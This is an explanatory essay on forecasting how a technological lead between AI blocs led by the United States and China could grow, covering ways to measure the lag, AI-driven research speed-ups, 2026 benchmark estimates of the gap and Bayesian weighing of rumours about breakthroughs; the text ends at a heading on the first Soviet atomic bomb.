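# Forecasting how fast a technological lead between rival blocs could grow

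## What it means to be years ahead of a rival

Analysts who forecast a technological lead estimate how far one bloc is ahead of another and how that gap will change. A bloc is a leading state and the allies that share its technology and trade controls. During the Cold War, American analysts made such forecasts about Soviet bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons. Today the forecasts are usually about artificial intelligence (AI) and the blocs led by the United States and China.

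The forecast often starts with a rumour that a laboratory in one bloc has made a breakthrough, typically a way to have AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Commentators then conclude that the bloc could be several years ahead of its rival within twelve months. Whether that can be true depends first on what "years ahead" means. People use the phrase for at least three quantities, and one of them cannot grow that much in a year, however good the breakthrough is.

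### Where the claim comes from

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of a reading guide to the book, explains how such a lead could arise. Leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next one, which is a modest head start when progress is ordinary. But if AI progress accelerates sharply, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds), and faster acceleration would widen the gap.

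Grace's guide also includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, and that a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea of a single company taking over, but it is weaker against a bloc, which starts with a large share of the world's researchers and money. In a remark that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano granted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war handily, and that this should take less time as progress speeds up.

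The 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that AI algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, researchers can get the same result each year with roughly a third of the computing they needed the year before, and efficiency grows 100,000-fold in ten years. Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could make those ten years of progress in one year or less. A companion essay in the same series, *Situational Awareness*, concluded that a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive.

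Finally, some believe that a lead helps its holder pull further ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this belief, without endorsing it, as part of a "dominance doctrine". According to that doctrine, once AI systems do the research, any gap "could only grow over time", so even a small lead at that moment becomes insurmountable. Anthropic, which builds frontier AI and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, makes a milder version of the argument in *2028* (2026). It holds that an advantage in computing leads to better algorithms and then to a durable lead, and that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

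These leads are in different units, so a bloc can be far ahead by one measure and barely ahead by another. Aschenbrenner's decade is an amount of progress, Anthropic's 12 to 24 months are most naturally read as a delay in calendar time, and the gap that can only grow is a difference in ability.

### Four measures of one lead

To see how the measures differ, suppose an index scores AI ability in points. The leader's frontier, meaning its most capable systems, released or not, is at 114, and the follower's is at 100. Both have gained two points a month for years.

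The *capability gap* is the distance between them on the scale, which here is 14 points. It is the most direct measure but the hardest to interpret, because a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability and a different index would give a different number.

The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If the follower scores 100 and the leader scores 114 after gaining two points a month, the leader passed 100 seven months ago, so the lag is seven months. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated a lead of this kind when it put American AI systems at least several months ahead of Chinese ones.

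The *catch-up time* is the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. Some of the follower's progress comes from *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower through publication, products, hiring, copying or theft. Suppose the follower's own research yields 0.6 points a month and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month, which at the present gap of 14 points adds another 1.4. Once the leader stops, diffusion adds less each month as the gap shrinks, until nearly all the follower's progress comes from its own research. Catching up therefore takes about twelve months, rather than the seven it would take at the follower's current pace of two points a month.

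In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) proves that a follower's catch-up time exceeds its lag if its own research runs at a steady speed and it had been keeping pace with the help of diffusion. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve.

*Old-pace years* measure progress by how many years it would have taken at the rate before the acceleration. In the example, the old pace is 24 points a year, so a 14-point gap is about 0.6 old-pace years, or seven months. This equals the calendar lag, as it always does while the leader's pace is constant, so there is no reason to distinguish the two measures until that pace changes.

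If the leader's research then runs ten times as fast for a year, the leader gains 240 points and reaches 354. The follower's position depends heavily on diffusion, so the table gives two cases. In one, diffusion continues to close a tenth of the gap each month. In the other, the leader blocks all diffusion, and the follower gains only the 0.6 points a month from its own research.

| Measure | Today | A year later, with diffusion | A year later, without diffusion |
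|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 14 points | 140 points | 247 points |
| Calendar lag | 7 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| Catch-up time | 12 months | 32 months | 34 years |
| Old-pace years | 0.6 | 5.8 | 10.3 |

In the case with diffusion, the follower ends the year at 214 points, a level the leader passed seven months earlier, so the lag is the same as at the start. But the gap in points is ten times as wide, and the leader would have needed almost six years to open it at the old pace. It is therefore correct to describe the leader as either seven months ahead or, at the old pace, nearly six years ahead.

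The 34-year figure assumes that the follower never improves its own research and learns nothing from its rival, so it should not be taken as a forecast. If the follower's own speed doubled after the leader stopped, the figure would halve. Catch-up time is the measure most sensitive to assumptions about the follower, and a forecaster can produce an alarming number by assuming that the follower is passive.

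Diffusion affects every row of the table, and one of its channels, *distillation*, has become the subject of a political dispute. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) explains, the developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one millions of queries through the same interface that ordinary customers use, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It does not get the stronger model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but acknowledged in the same memo that the copies fall short of the originals' full performance. Because distillation requires the stronger model's answers, a leader can block it by keeping its best system for internal use, though spies and departing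 staff remain a risk.

### Why the calendar lag cannot jump

The calendar lag can grow by at most twelve months in a year, provided the follower does not go backwards. Showing this requires no data about AI. Let *t* be today's date and *s* the date on which the leader stood where the follower stands now, so the lag is *t* − *s*. In twelve months, the follower will be at the same level or a higher one, which the leader reached on date *s* or later. The new lag will therefore be at most (*t* + 12 months) − *s*, which is the old lag plus twelve months.

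So the lag can grow by at most one month per month. A seven-month lag today cannot exceed nineteen months a year from now. This limit is the same whether the leader speeds up tenfold or a thousandfold, because the leader's speed does not appear in the derivation. The lag grows by the full twelve months only if the follower makes no progress all year. If the follower instead makes the progress that took the leader six months, the lag grows by six months. The lag can exceed two years within a year only if it already exceeds one year.

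Three things can seem to break the limit. The follower can go backwards, for example if it loses the data centres or foreign chips on which its best systems run. The first estimate can be wrong: if the leader turns out to have kept a stronger model hidden for eight months, the measured lag jumps overnight, although the true lag was that long all along. And analysts can switch from measuring general ability to measuring a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, in which the follower may have been further behind from the start. The second is especially relevant to rumours about unreleased systems, which are partly news about how large the lead already was.

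The limit is a useful check on published claims. If Anthropic's 12 to 24 months means calendar lag, and the lag was seven months when the company wrote in May 2026, then a 12-month lag is easily achievable by 2028. A 24-month lag is possible no earlier than October 2027, and by then only if Chinese laboratories had made no progress since May 2026. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that China stays only three to six months behind through 2028 in the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional forecast in which AI comes to automate its own research. A calendar lag can therefore stay short even when progress is extremely fast.

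In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead of between four months and three years could bring a decisive strategic advantage in a period of fast AI progress, and that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* retracts a key step in that argument, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas the leader keeps secret with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a one-year lead requires ten times as many secret ideas. He compares the rivals to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the interval stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind at both cars' backs, which stands for discoveries available to everybody, the distance still grows slightly but the interval shrinks a great deal.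 Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through a period of fast AI progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

Separating the capability gap from the calendar lag resolves much of the disagreement over whether a lead at the moment of automation can only grow. When two blocs follow the same accelerating path, the capability gap widens but the calendar lag does not. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of that distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three. A six-month lag therefore amounts to about 6 percent of the distance at the start, while a three-month lag at the end amounts to half.

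A claim that a bloc will gain a multi-year lead within a year must therefore refer to old-pace years or catch-up time, unless the bloc was already more than a year ahead. Such a claim can still be true and important. Old-pace years are useful for judging how much better the leader's technology is. *Situational Awareness* in effect uses them when it compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the 20 to 30 years of military technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in the Gulf War. At ten times the old pace, two or three calendar years would bring 20 or 30 old-pace years of progress. Such a lead would not necessarily let the leader dominate its rival. Catch-up time is useful for deciding how long the leader could pause before its rival caught up.

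### How AI could speed up AI research

Large claims about old-pace years depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* traces this idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapidly accelerating progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The *research speed-up* is how many times faster research advances with AI's help than without it.

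AI research consists of reading the literature, thinking of an idea, writing code to test it, running the experiment, interpreting the result and starting again. All of this happens on computers, so a capable enough AI system could do it without robots or a physical laboratory. Once a company has one such system, it can run many copies. *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred that a leading AI company had.

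Aschenbrenner expected this million-fold increase in effort to speed up research only about tenfold. The main reason is *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and adding a million researchers does not add any. Aschenbrenner argued that better researchers waste less compute because they avoid bugs, choose their experiments well and learn more from small ones. He also reported a counterargument from a friend, James Bradbury, that if extra research effort mattered so much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning would contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories than they do.

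Partial automation also limits how fast research can speed up. If AI does 70 percent of the work instantly and people do the other 30 percent at their usual speed, research runs at most about 3.3 times as fast. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that nobody knows under what conditions the loop would start or where it would level off.

If algorithms improved ten times faster, a year would still bring less than ten years' worth of AI progress. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and most of the rest comes from more compute, which builders must still manufacture, install and power. If the split is even and compute keeps growing at its old rate, the year would bring as much progress as 5.5 years at the old pace. This estimate assumes that the tenfold speed-up happens.

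### A jump and a change of pace

A breakthrough can raise the leader's level once, or it can raise the rate at which the leader advances. In the earlier example, the leader is at 114 points and the follower at 100. For simplicity, this comparison ignores diffusion and assumes the follower keeps gaining two points a month. In the first case, a new training method lifts the leader by 48 points overnight, equal to two years of progress at the old pace, and the leader then goes back to gaining two points a month. In the second case, there is no jump, but the leader starts gaining six points a month and continues at that pace. After twelve months, the leader is at 186 and the gap is 62 points in both cases. After twenty-four months, the gap is still 62 points with the jump, but 110 points and growing with the faster pace.

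An observer who sees only the first year's total cannot tell which of the two has happened. The calendar lag is misleading at first. Just after the overnight jump it is still seven months, because the leader was at 100 seven months earlier with or without the jump. It stays at seven months for another seven months, while the follower works through levels that the leader passed before the breakthrough. It then climbs month by month and settles at 31 months when the follower reaches 162, so it shows the full two extra years only when more than two and a half years have passed since the jump.

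The two kinds of breakthrough also spread differently. A jump often depends on an idea that can leak in a conversation. A follower that learns the idea can make the same jump, and the gap falls back towards 14 points. A faster pace from automated researchers depends on compute as well as ideas, so a follower that learns the method may lack the chips to use it at the same scale. Theft could still give the follower part of the acceleration. *Situational Awareness* warns that a rival that stole the weights of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion.

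In a full intelligence explosion, each advance speeds up research again. In Gan's scenario, research with the same compute runs ten times as fast at the end as at the start. If new ideas become harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them, the acceleration dies away and leaves the leader with a large one-off jump. *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that the evidence favours continued acceleration, and that the initial boost in research effort would carry progress a long way in any case. For a forecast limited to twelve months, the size of that boost may matter more than whether the acceleration can sustain itself, but it matters less for the years after.

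After choosing a unit of measurement, the forecaster estimates the current gap, then judges whether the rumoured breakthrough is real and, if so, whether it is a one-time jump or a change of pace. The forecaster next estimates how far the leader will advance over the coming year and how much the rival will catch up in that time, both through its own research and through diffusion. Finally, the forecaster converts the remaining lead into military or economic terms and combines the estimates, with their uncertainties, into one forecast.

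## Measuring the gap between the United States and China today

In 2026, analysts estimated that the best Chinese AI models were from about one month to about nine months behind the best American ones. Other figures from that year express the gap in percentages, index points or places in a ranking. The estimates disagree mostly because analysts use different tests, compare different models and count from different dates when they convert test scores into a lag.

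### From a test score to a lag in months

A benchmark is a scored set of tasks, such as several hundred science questions or a collection of software bugs to fix. No single benchmark can measure AI progress for long. At first nearly every model fails it, and a year or two later the best models get almost everything right, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Analysts therefore begin by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

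Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of results. In the simplest version, each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the odds that the model solves the task are *e* to the power (*θ* − *δ*). When ability equals difficulty the odds are even, and every extra 1.1 units of ability triples them. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed scores. Analysts can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided results from enough other models link the benchmarks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Epoch's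 version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability.

The analyst next finds when an American model first reached the best Chinese score, and subtracts that date from the Chinese model's release date. In Epoch's table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scores 145.26. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, was the first American model to reach that level, with 146.76. Qwen3 was therefore 100 days, or about 3.3 months, behind.

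That figure is sensitive to the uncertainty in Qwen3's score, and even more so to the choice of date for o3. Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3 runs from 141.93 to 148.42. At the top of that range, Qwen3 would have beaten both o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which had come out two weeks earlier and scored 147.42, and there would have been no lag. The same table gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, nearly four months before customers could use it. Counting from the announcement makes the lag 7.1 months.

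Epoch AI's published scores also change, because it refits the scale as new results come in. Between its December 2025 and May 2026 tables, DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 144.60 to 146.46, while the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 152.87 to 150.94. OpenAI's best models were gaining about one point a month in that period, so a two-point revision can change the measured lag by roughly two months.

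The lag is also hard to measure because models arrive in steps, and an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. Counting from the first American model above that score gives the shortest defensible lag, and counting from the last one below it gives the longest. scaling01 instead fits a smooth trend to each country's best models and measures the time between the two curves. This estimate is steadier, but it would smooth over a real break in either country's progress.

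Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 3.3-month gap in the example is just below that range, so Epoch must treat dates or near-ties a little differently.

### The main estimates

Many of the 2026 estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. This is almost a comparison of China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. But Alibaba keeps its large Qwen 4 model closed, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo is American.

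The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking and combines short exercises with simulated attacks on whole computer networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch, uses a version of the ECI that covers hacking.

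The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It uses the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

| Estimate | Date | Models behind the frontier | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese models | General ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
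| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some private tests | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General ability | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Barry | By November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
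| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

AISI's estimate is narrower than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

Two more articles from December 2026 give similar estimates. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. ChinaTalk takes its figure largely from Epoch, so it adds little independent evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents Barry's result as a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Barry measured only hacking.

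### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

The measured gap varies greatly with the test used, as results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, show. DeepSeek's own published results put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates a lag of 2.2 months using the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking. On AISI's short hacking exercises, the model matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months older.

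In CAISI's individual tests, the gap was small in science and mathematics but large in program translation and abstract reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90 percent and OpenAI's leading GPT-5.5 got 96. On three mathematics contests, the two models were within four percentage points of each other. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. On the partly private ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek got 46 percent and GPT-5.5 got 79. In CAISI's combined rating, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, which makes its odds of solving a given task more than twelve times as high.

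Saturation explains part of this. When two models both score above 90 percent, the test can show little difference between them. Tuning may explain another part, since developers can train on material that resembles public tests but not on tests they have never seen. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that subtle tuning is the industry standard and that many companies buy data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. If American laboratories do this as much as Chinese ones, tuning inflates the scores on both sides and distorts the measured lag less than a sceptic of Chinese results might expect.

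CAISI's comparison doesn't separate tuning from real weakness. PortBench and the hacking tests require long sequences of actions, and DeepSeek's model may be worse at those. CAISI also has a national interest in the result, though it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any scores. I would still give its figure more weight than DeepSeek's, because a developer chooses which results to publish and has an incentive to choose flattering ones.

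Testers also have to decide how much computing each model may use. AISI set the same limit for every model, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A full run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a limit in dollars would have allowed DeepSeek's model about seventy times as many tokens as Claude. By contrast, scaling01 argues that benchmark scores make Chinese models look too strong, because the scores don't account for the extra reasoning those models need or for how many copies a country has enough chips to run.

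Outdated benchmarks also make the lag look smaller than it is. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each with its own tests. A closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of an era, and the others then work out what it did and close most of the distance. An analyst who still uses the previous era's tests will therefore see the follower catching up just as the leader is pulling away on something new.

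### Percentages, points and ranks

Several of the most widely repeated figures are percentages. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the American lead at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

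Stanford's percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 and the highest-rated Chinese model, Kimi K3, with 1488, a difference of 39 points, or 2.6 percent.

That percentage means very little, because only differences between ratings matter and the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.5 percent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 7.4 percent, with no change in the models. The share of votes the leading model would win against the other is more informative, and a 39-point lead corresponds to about 56 percent.

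The same ratings can also show how far China lags in time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, had a rating of 1503 in that November week, well above Kimi K3. An American model at least as good as China's best had therefore been available for more than nine months. A small difference in Arena points, such as the 2.6 percent gap, can represent a long lag because voters' preferences separate recent models only weakly.

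Points on other scales don't convert to months at a fixed rate either. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed by 8 ECI points and four months on average in 2026. It noted that about 8 points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

The gap measured by the Intelligence Index can change when the index's scale changes. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. In August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware.

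Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November, so the 13-point drop in Chinese AI's score does not reflect a loss of ability, and the 18-point gap in November is not comparable with the three-point gap in August. Raschka chose the Progress Index to avoid this problem. On that index, Fable 5.2 scored 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

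### Kimi K3 and the stability of the gap

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was seven days old, so it looked as if China had almost caught up.

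Other tests gave different results. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks covered vision or agents, and none covered hacking or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Overall, scaling01 put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score.

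The gap in hacking was wider still. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

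ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Intelligence Index by 15 September. It had dropped six places in two months, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released stronger models. But a model's rank doesn't show how far it trails the models above it. In August, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* showed GLM-5.3 in eighth place, only three points behind Claude Opus 5.

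In September, Mozilla estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind, which Tom's Hardware covered at the time in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This was a conditional forecast rather than a measurement. It started from Mozilla's estimate and assumed that tighter chip controls and new defences against distillation would slow Chinese laboratories further.

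Raschka's figures, which all use the same index, suggest that the gap has changed much less. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better Chinese model.

The lag therefore follows a sawtooth pattern, rising by one day per day until a better Chinese model appears and then dropping. On the day of such a release, the lag is near its lowest point. If a new best Chinese model arrives about every hundred days, the average lag is about fifty days longer than the lag at release. This variation is enough to make China look almost level with the United States in one month and far behind a few months later, even if neither side's underlying pace of progress has changed.

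### Unreleased models

All these estimates use public release dates, but the frontier includes models that only their developers can use. Anthropic's employees began using a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April.

In principle, the true lag is simply the measured lag plus the time the American developer held its model back, minus the time the Chinese developer held back the model that matched it. The two lags are the same when both developers wait equally long, but if American laboratories wait three months and Chinese laboratories wait one, the true lag is two months longer.

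ChinaTalk adds about two months for this reason, citing evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to release their models quickly. The adjustment is the writer's personal estimate, and delays vary from model to model. Chinese developers sometimes wait too. Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because hackers might misuse them. Raschka counts from the day the weights become public, so a delay like that lengthens the measured lag even if paying customers can already use the model.

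A recent jump by the leader is also hard to see in a backward-looking lag. AISI said the advances in hacking by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April were among the largest it had observed, and warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. In July, scaling01 estimated from trends that Chinese models would reach the general ability of Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its launch. The backward-looking lag at the time was about five months, because it was based on a level that American models had passed before Mythos Preview came out.

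### The size of the gap in December 2026

The best single estimate is that released Chinese models lag American ones in general ability by about six months, with a plausible range of three to nine. The low end comes from Raschka's figure of 93 days, which counts from the first American model to score above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American frontier was still below that score when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, 177 days before Raschka's estimate, so the Progress Index is consistent with a lag of anywhere from three to nearly six months.

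Broader tests give longer estimates of the lag. In July, the ECI put Kimi K3 about two months further behind than the Progress Index did. If a similar difference holds for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag would be about five months. CAISI's private tests put an earlier model eight months behind. The lag is probably shorter than six months in everyday coding, where Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier, and longer than six months in hacking.

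The error in published estimates of the gap is mostly systematic, so averaging more of them will not remove it. Many rely on the same few indexes, and their confidence intervals cover the uncertainty in the scores but not the choice of tests or dates. Unreleased models probably add a month or two to the American lead, which would make it seven or eight months.

At the high end of the range, the calendar lag is eleven months, including two for unreleased models. It can grow by at most twelve months by December 2027, so even on this estimate it would be less than two years then.

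## Weighing a rumour of a breakthrough

A rumour of a breakthrough should change the estimate of a lead only in proportion to how likely it is to be true. This is hard to judge, because the people who know the truth often have reasons to hide or exaggerate it, and most other people are repeating one another. American intelligence analysts had the same problem during the Cold War. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, and they later forecast several times more Soviet bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union turned out to have.

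### A procedure for testing a rumour

The forecaster begins by replacing a claim nobody can check, such as that a laboratory has "cracked self-improvement", with one specific enough to be proved false, such as that its researchers now work five times as fast as they did in January. The size of the claim also matters. Leading AI developers produce a new best model every few months, so a rumour of one is probably true and hardly changes the forecast. A fivefold research speed-up would change the forecast a great deal but is much less likely to be real.

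The forecaster next asks who could know. An engineer who uses the system every day knows more than an investor who saw a demonstration, and the investor knows more than someone who read about it online. The forecaster also asks who gains if people believe the claim. A developer may gain customers, a defence ministry may get a larger budget, and a government may deter its rival by looking stronger than it is. A claim from someone who stands to gain may still be true, but it is weaker evidence because the speaker would have a reason to make it even if it were false.

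The forecaster then decides whether the rumour describes a one-time jump or a change in the rate of progress. A single impressive model is consistent with either, so it usually takes two or three more releases to tell them apart.

Before looking for confirmation, the forecaster lists the signs that should be visible if the rumour were true, and what else could produce them. Writing the list first makes it harder to count every new fact in the rumour's favour.

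| Sign | What a real breakthrough might produce | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Sudden large orders or rentals, as the developer scales up a method that works | Ordinary growth of the industry |
| Power use | New substations and generators at a data centre | More customers for existing models |
| Hiring | Fewer openings for researchers whose work AI now does | A shortage of money |
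| Publication | Silence on a subject about which the researchers used to publish | Commercial secrecy |
| Product quality | Several releases in a row that beat the old trend | Larger training runs, or tuning to public tests |

A halt in publication has been a good clue at least once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The silence was informative because journals had previously printed such papers. Leading AI laboratories already keep most of their best methods secret, so one more unpublished method is hard to notice. A lack of chip purchases doesn't rule out a breakthrough, because a better algorithm may need no new chips at first.

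Product quality is the best of these signs because it reflects capability most directly, while the others mostly measure resources. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American commentators often mistake Chinese resources for capabilities and stated ambitions for achievements. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power does little for AI without advanced chips. Stories about star researchers returning to China are also misleading. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

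### Updating the probability

The last step is to combine the evidence with a prior probability, which is how likely the claim seemed before the evidence arrived. Suppose a forecaster thinks about 3 percent of rumours this dramatic are true, which gives odds of 3 to 97. Someone inside the laboratory then tells a journalist that the breakthrough is real. The forecaster judges that such a report had an 80 percent chance of appearing if the claim were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false, since insiders exaggerate and journalists misunderstand. The report is therefore four times as likely if the claim is true.

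Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. The odds become 12 to 97, which is a probability of 12/109, or about 11 percent. The report makes the claim nearly four times as probable, but the claim is still probably false. Even so, an 11 percent chance may justify spending money to find out more.

The same numbers apply when an expected sign fails to appear. If the report had an 80 percent chance of appearing under a true claim and a 20 percent chance under a false one, its absence is four times likelier if the claim is false. The odds that the claim is true fall to 0.75 to 97, a probability of about 0.8 percent. This step is easy to forget because nobody reports the absence of a leak.

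Repeated reports cause a larger error. Suppose three newspapers run the story and all three rely on the same insider. A forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies the odds by four for each report, which gives odds of 192 to 97, or 66 percent. The correct figure is still about 11 percent, because the second and third articles were likely to appear once the first had, whether or not the insider was right.

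| Prior probability | One source | Two independent sources | One source counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 3% | 11% | 33% | 66% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |

The prior matters about as much as the evidence, and there is no table of past AI rumours to calculate it from. Two careful people could reasonably start at 1 percent and 10 percent, and the same report would move them to 4 percent and 31 percent. It would take more independent evidence, not retellings of that report, to bring their estimates together.

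### The first Soviet atomic bomb

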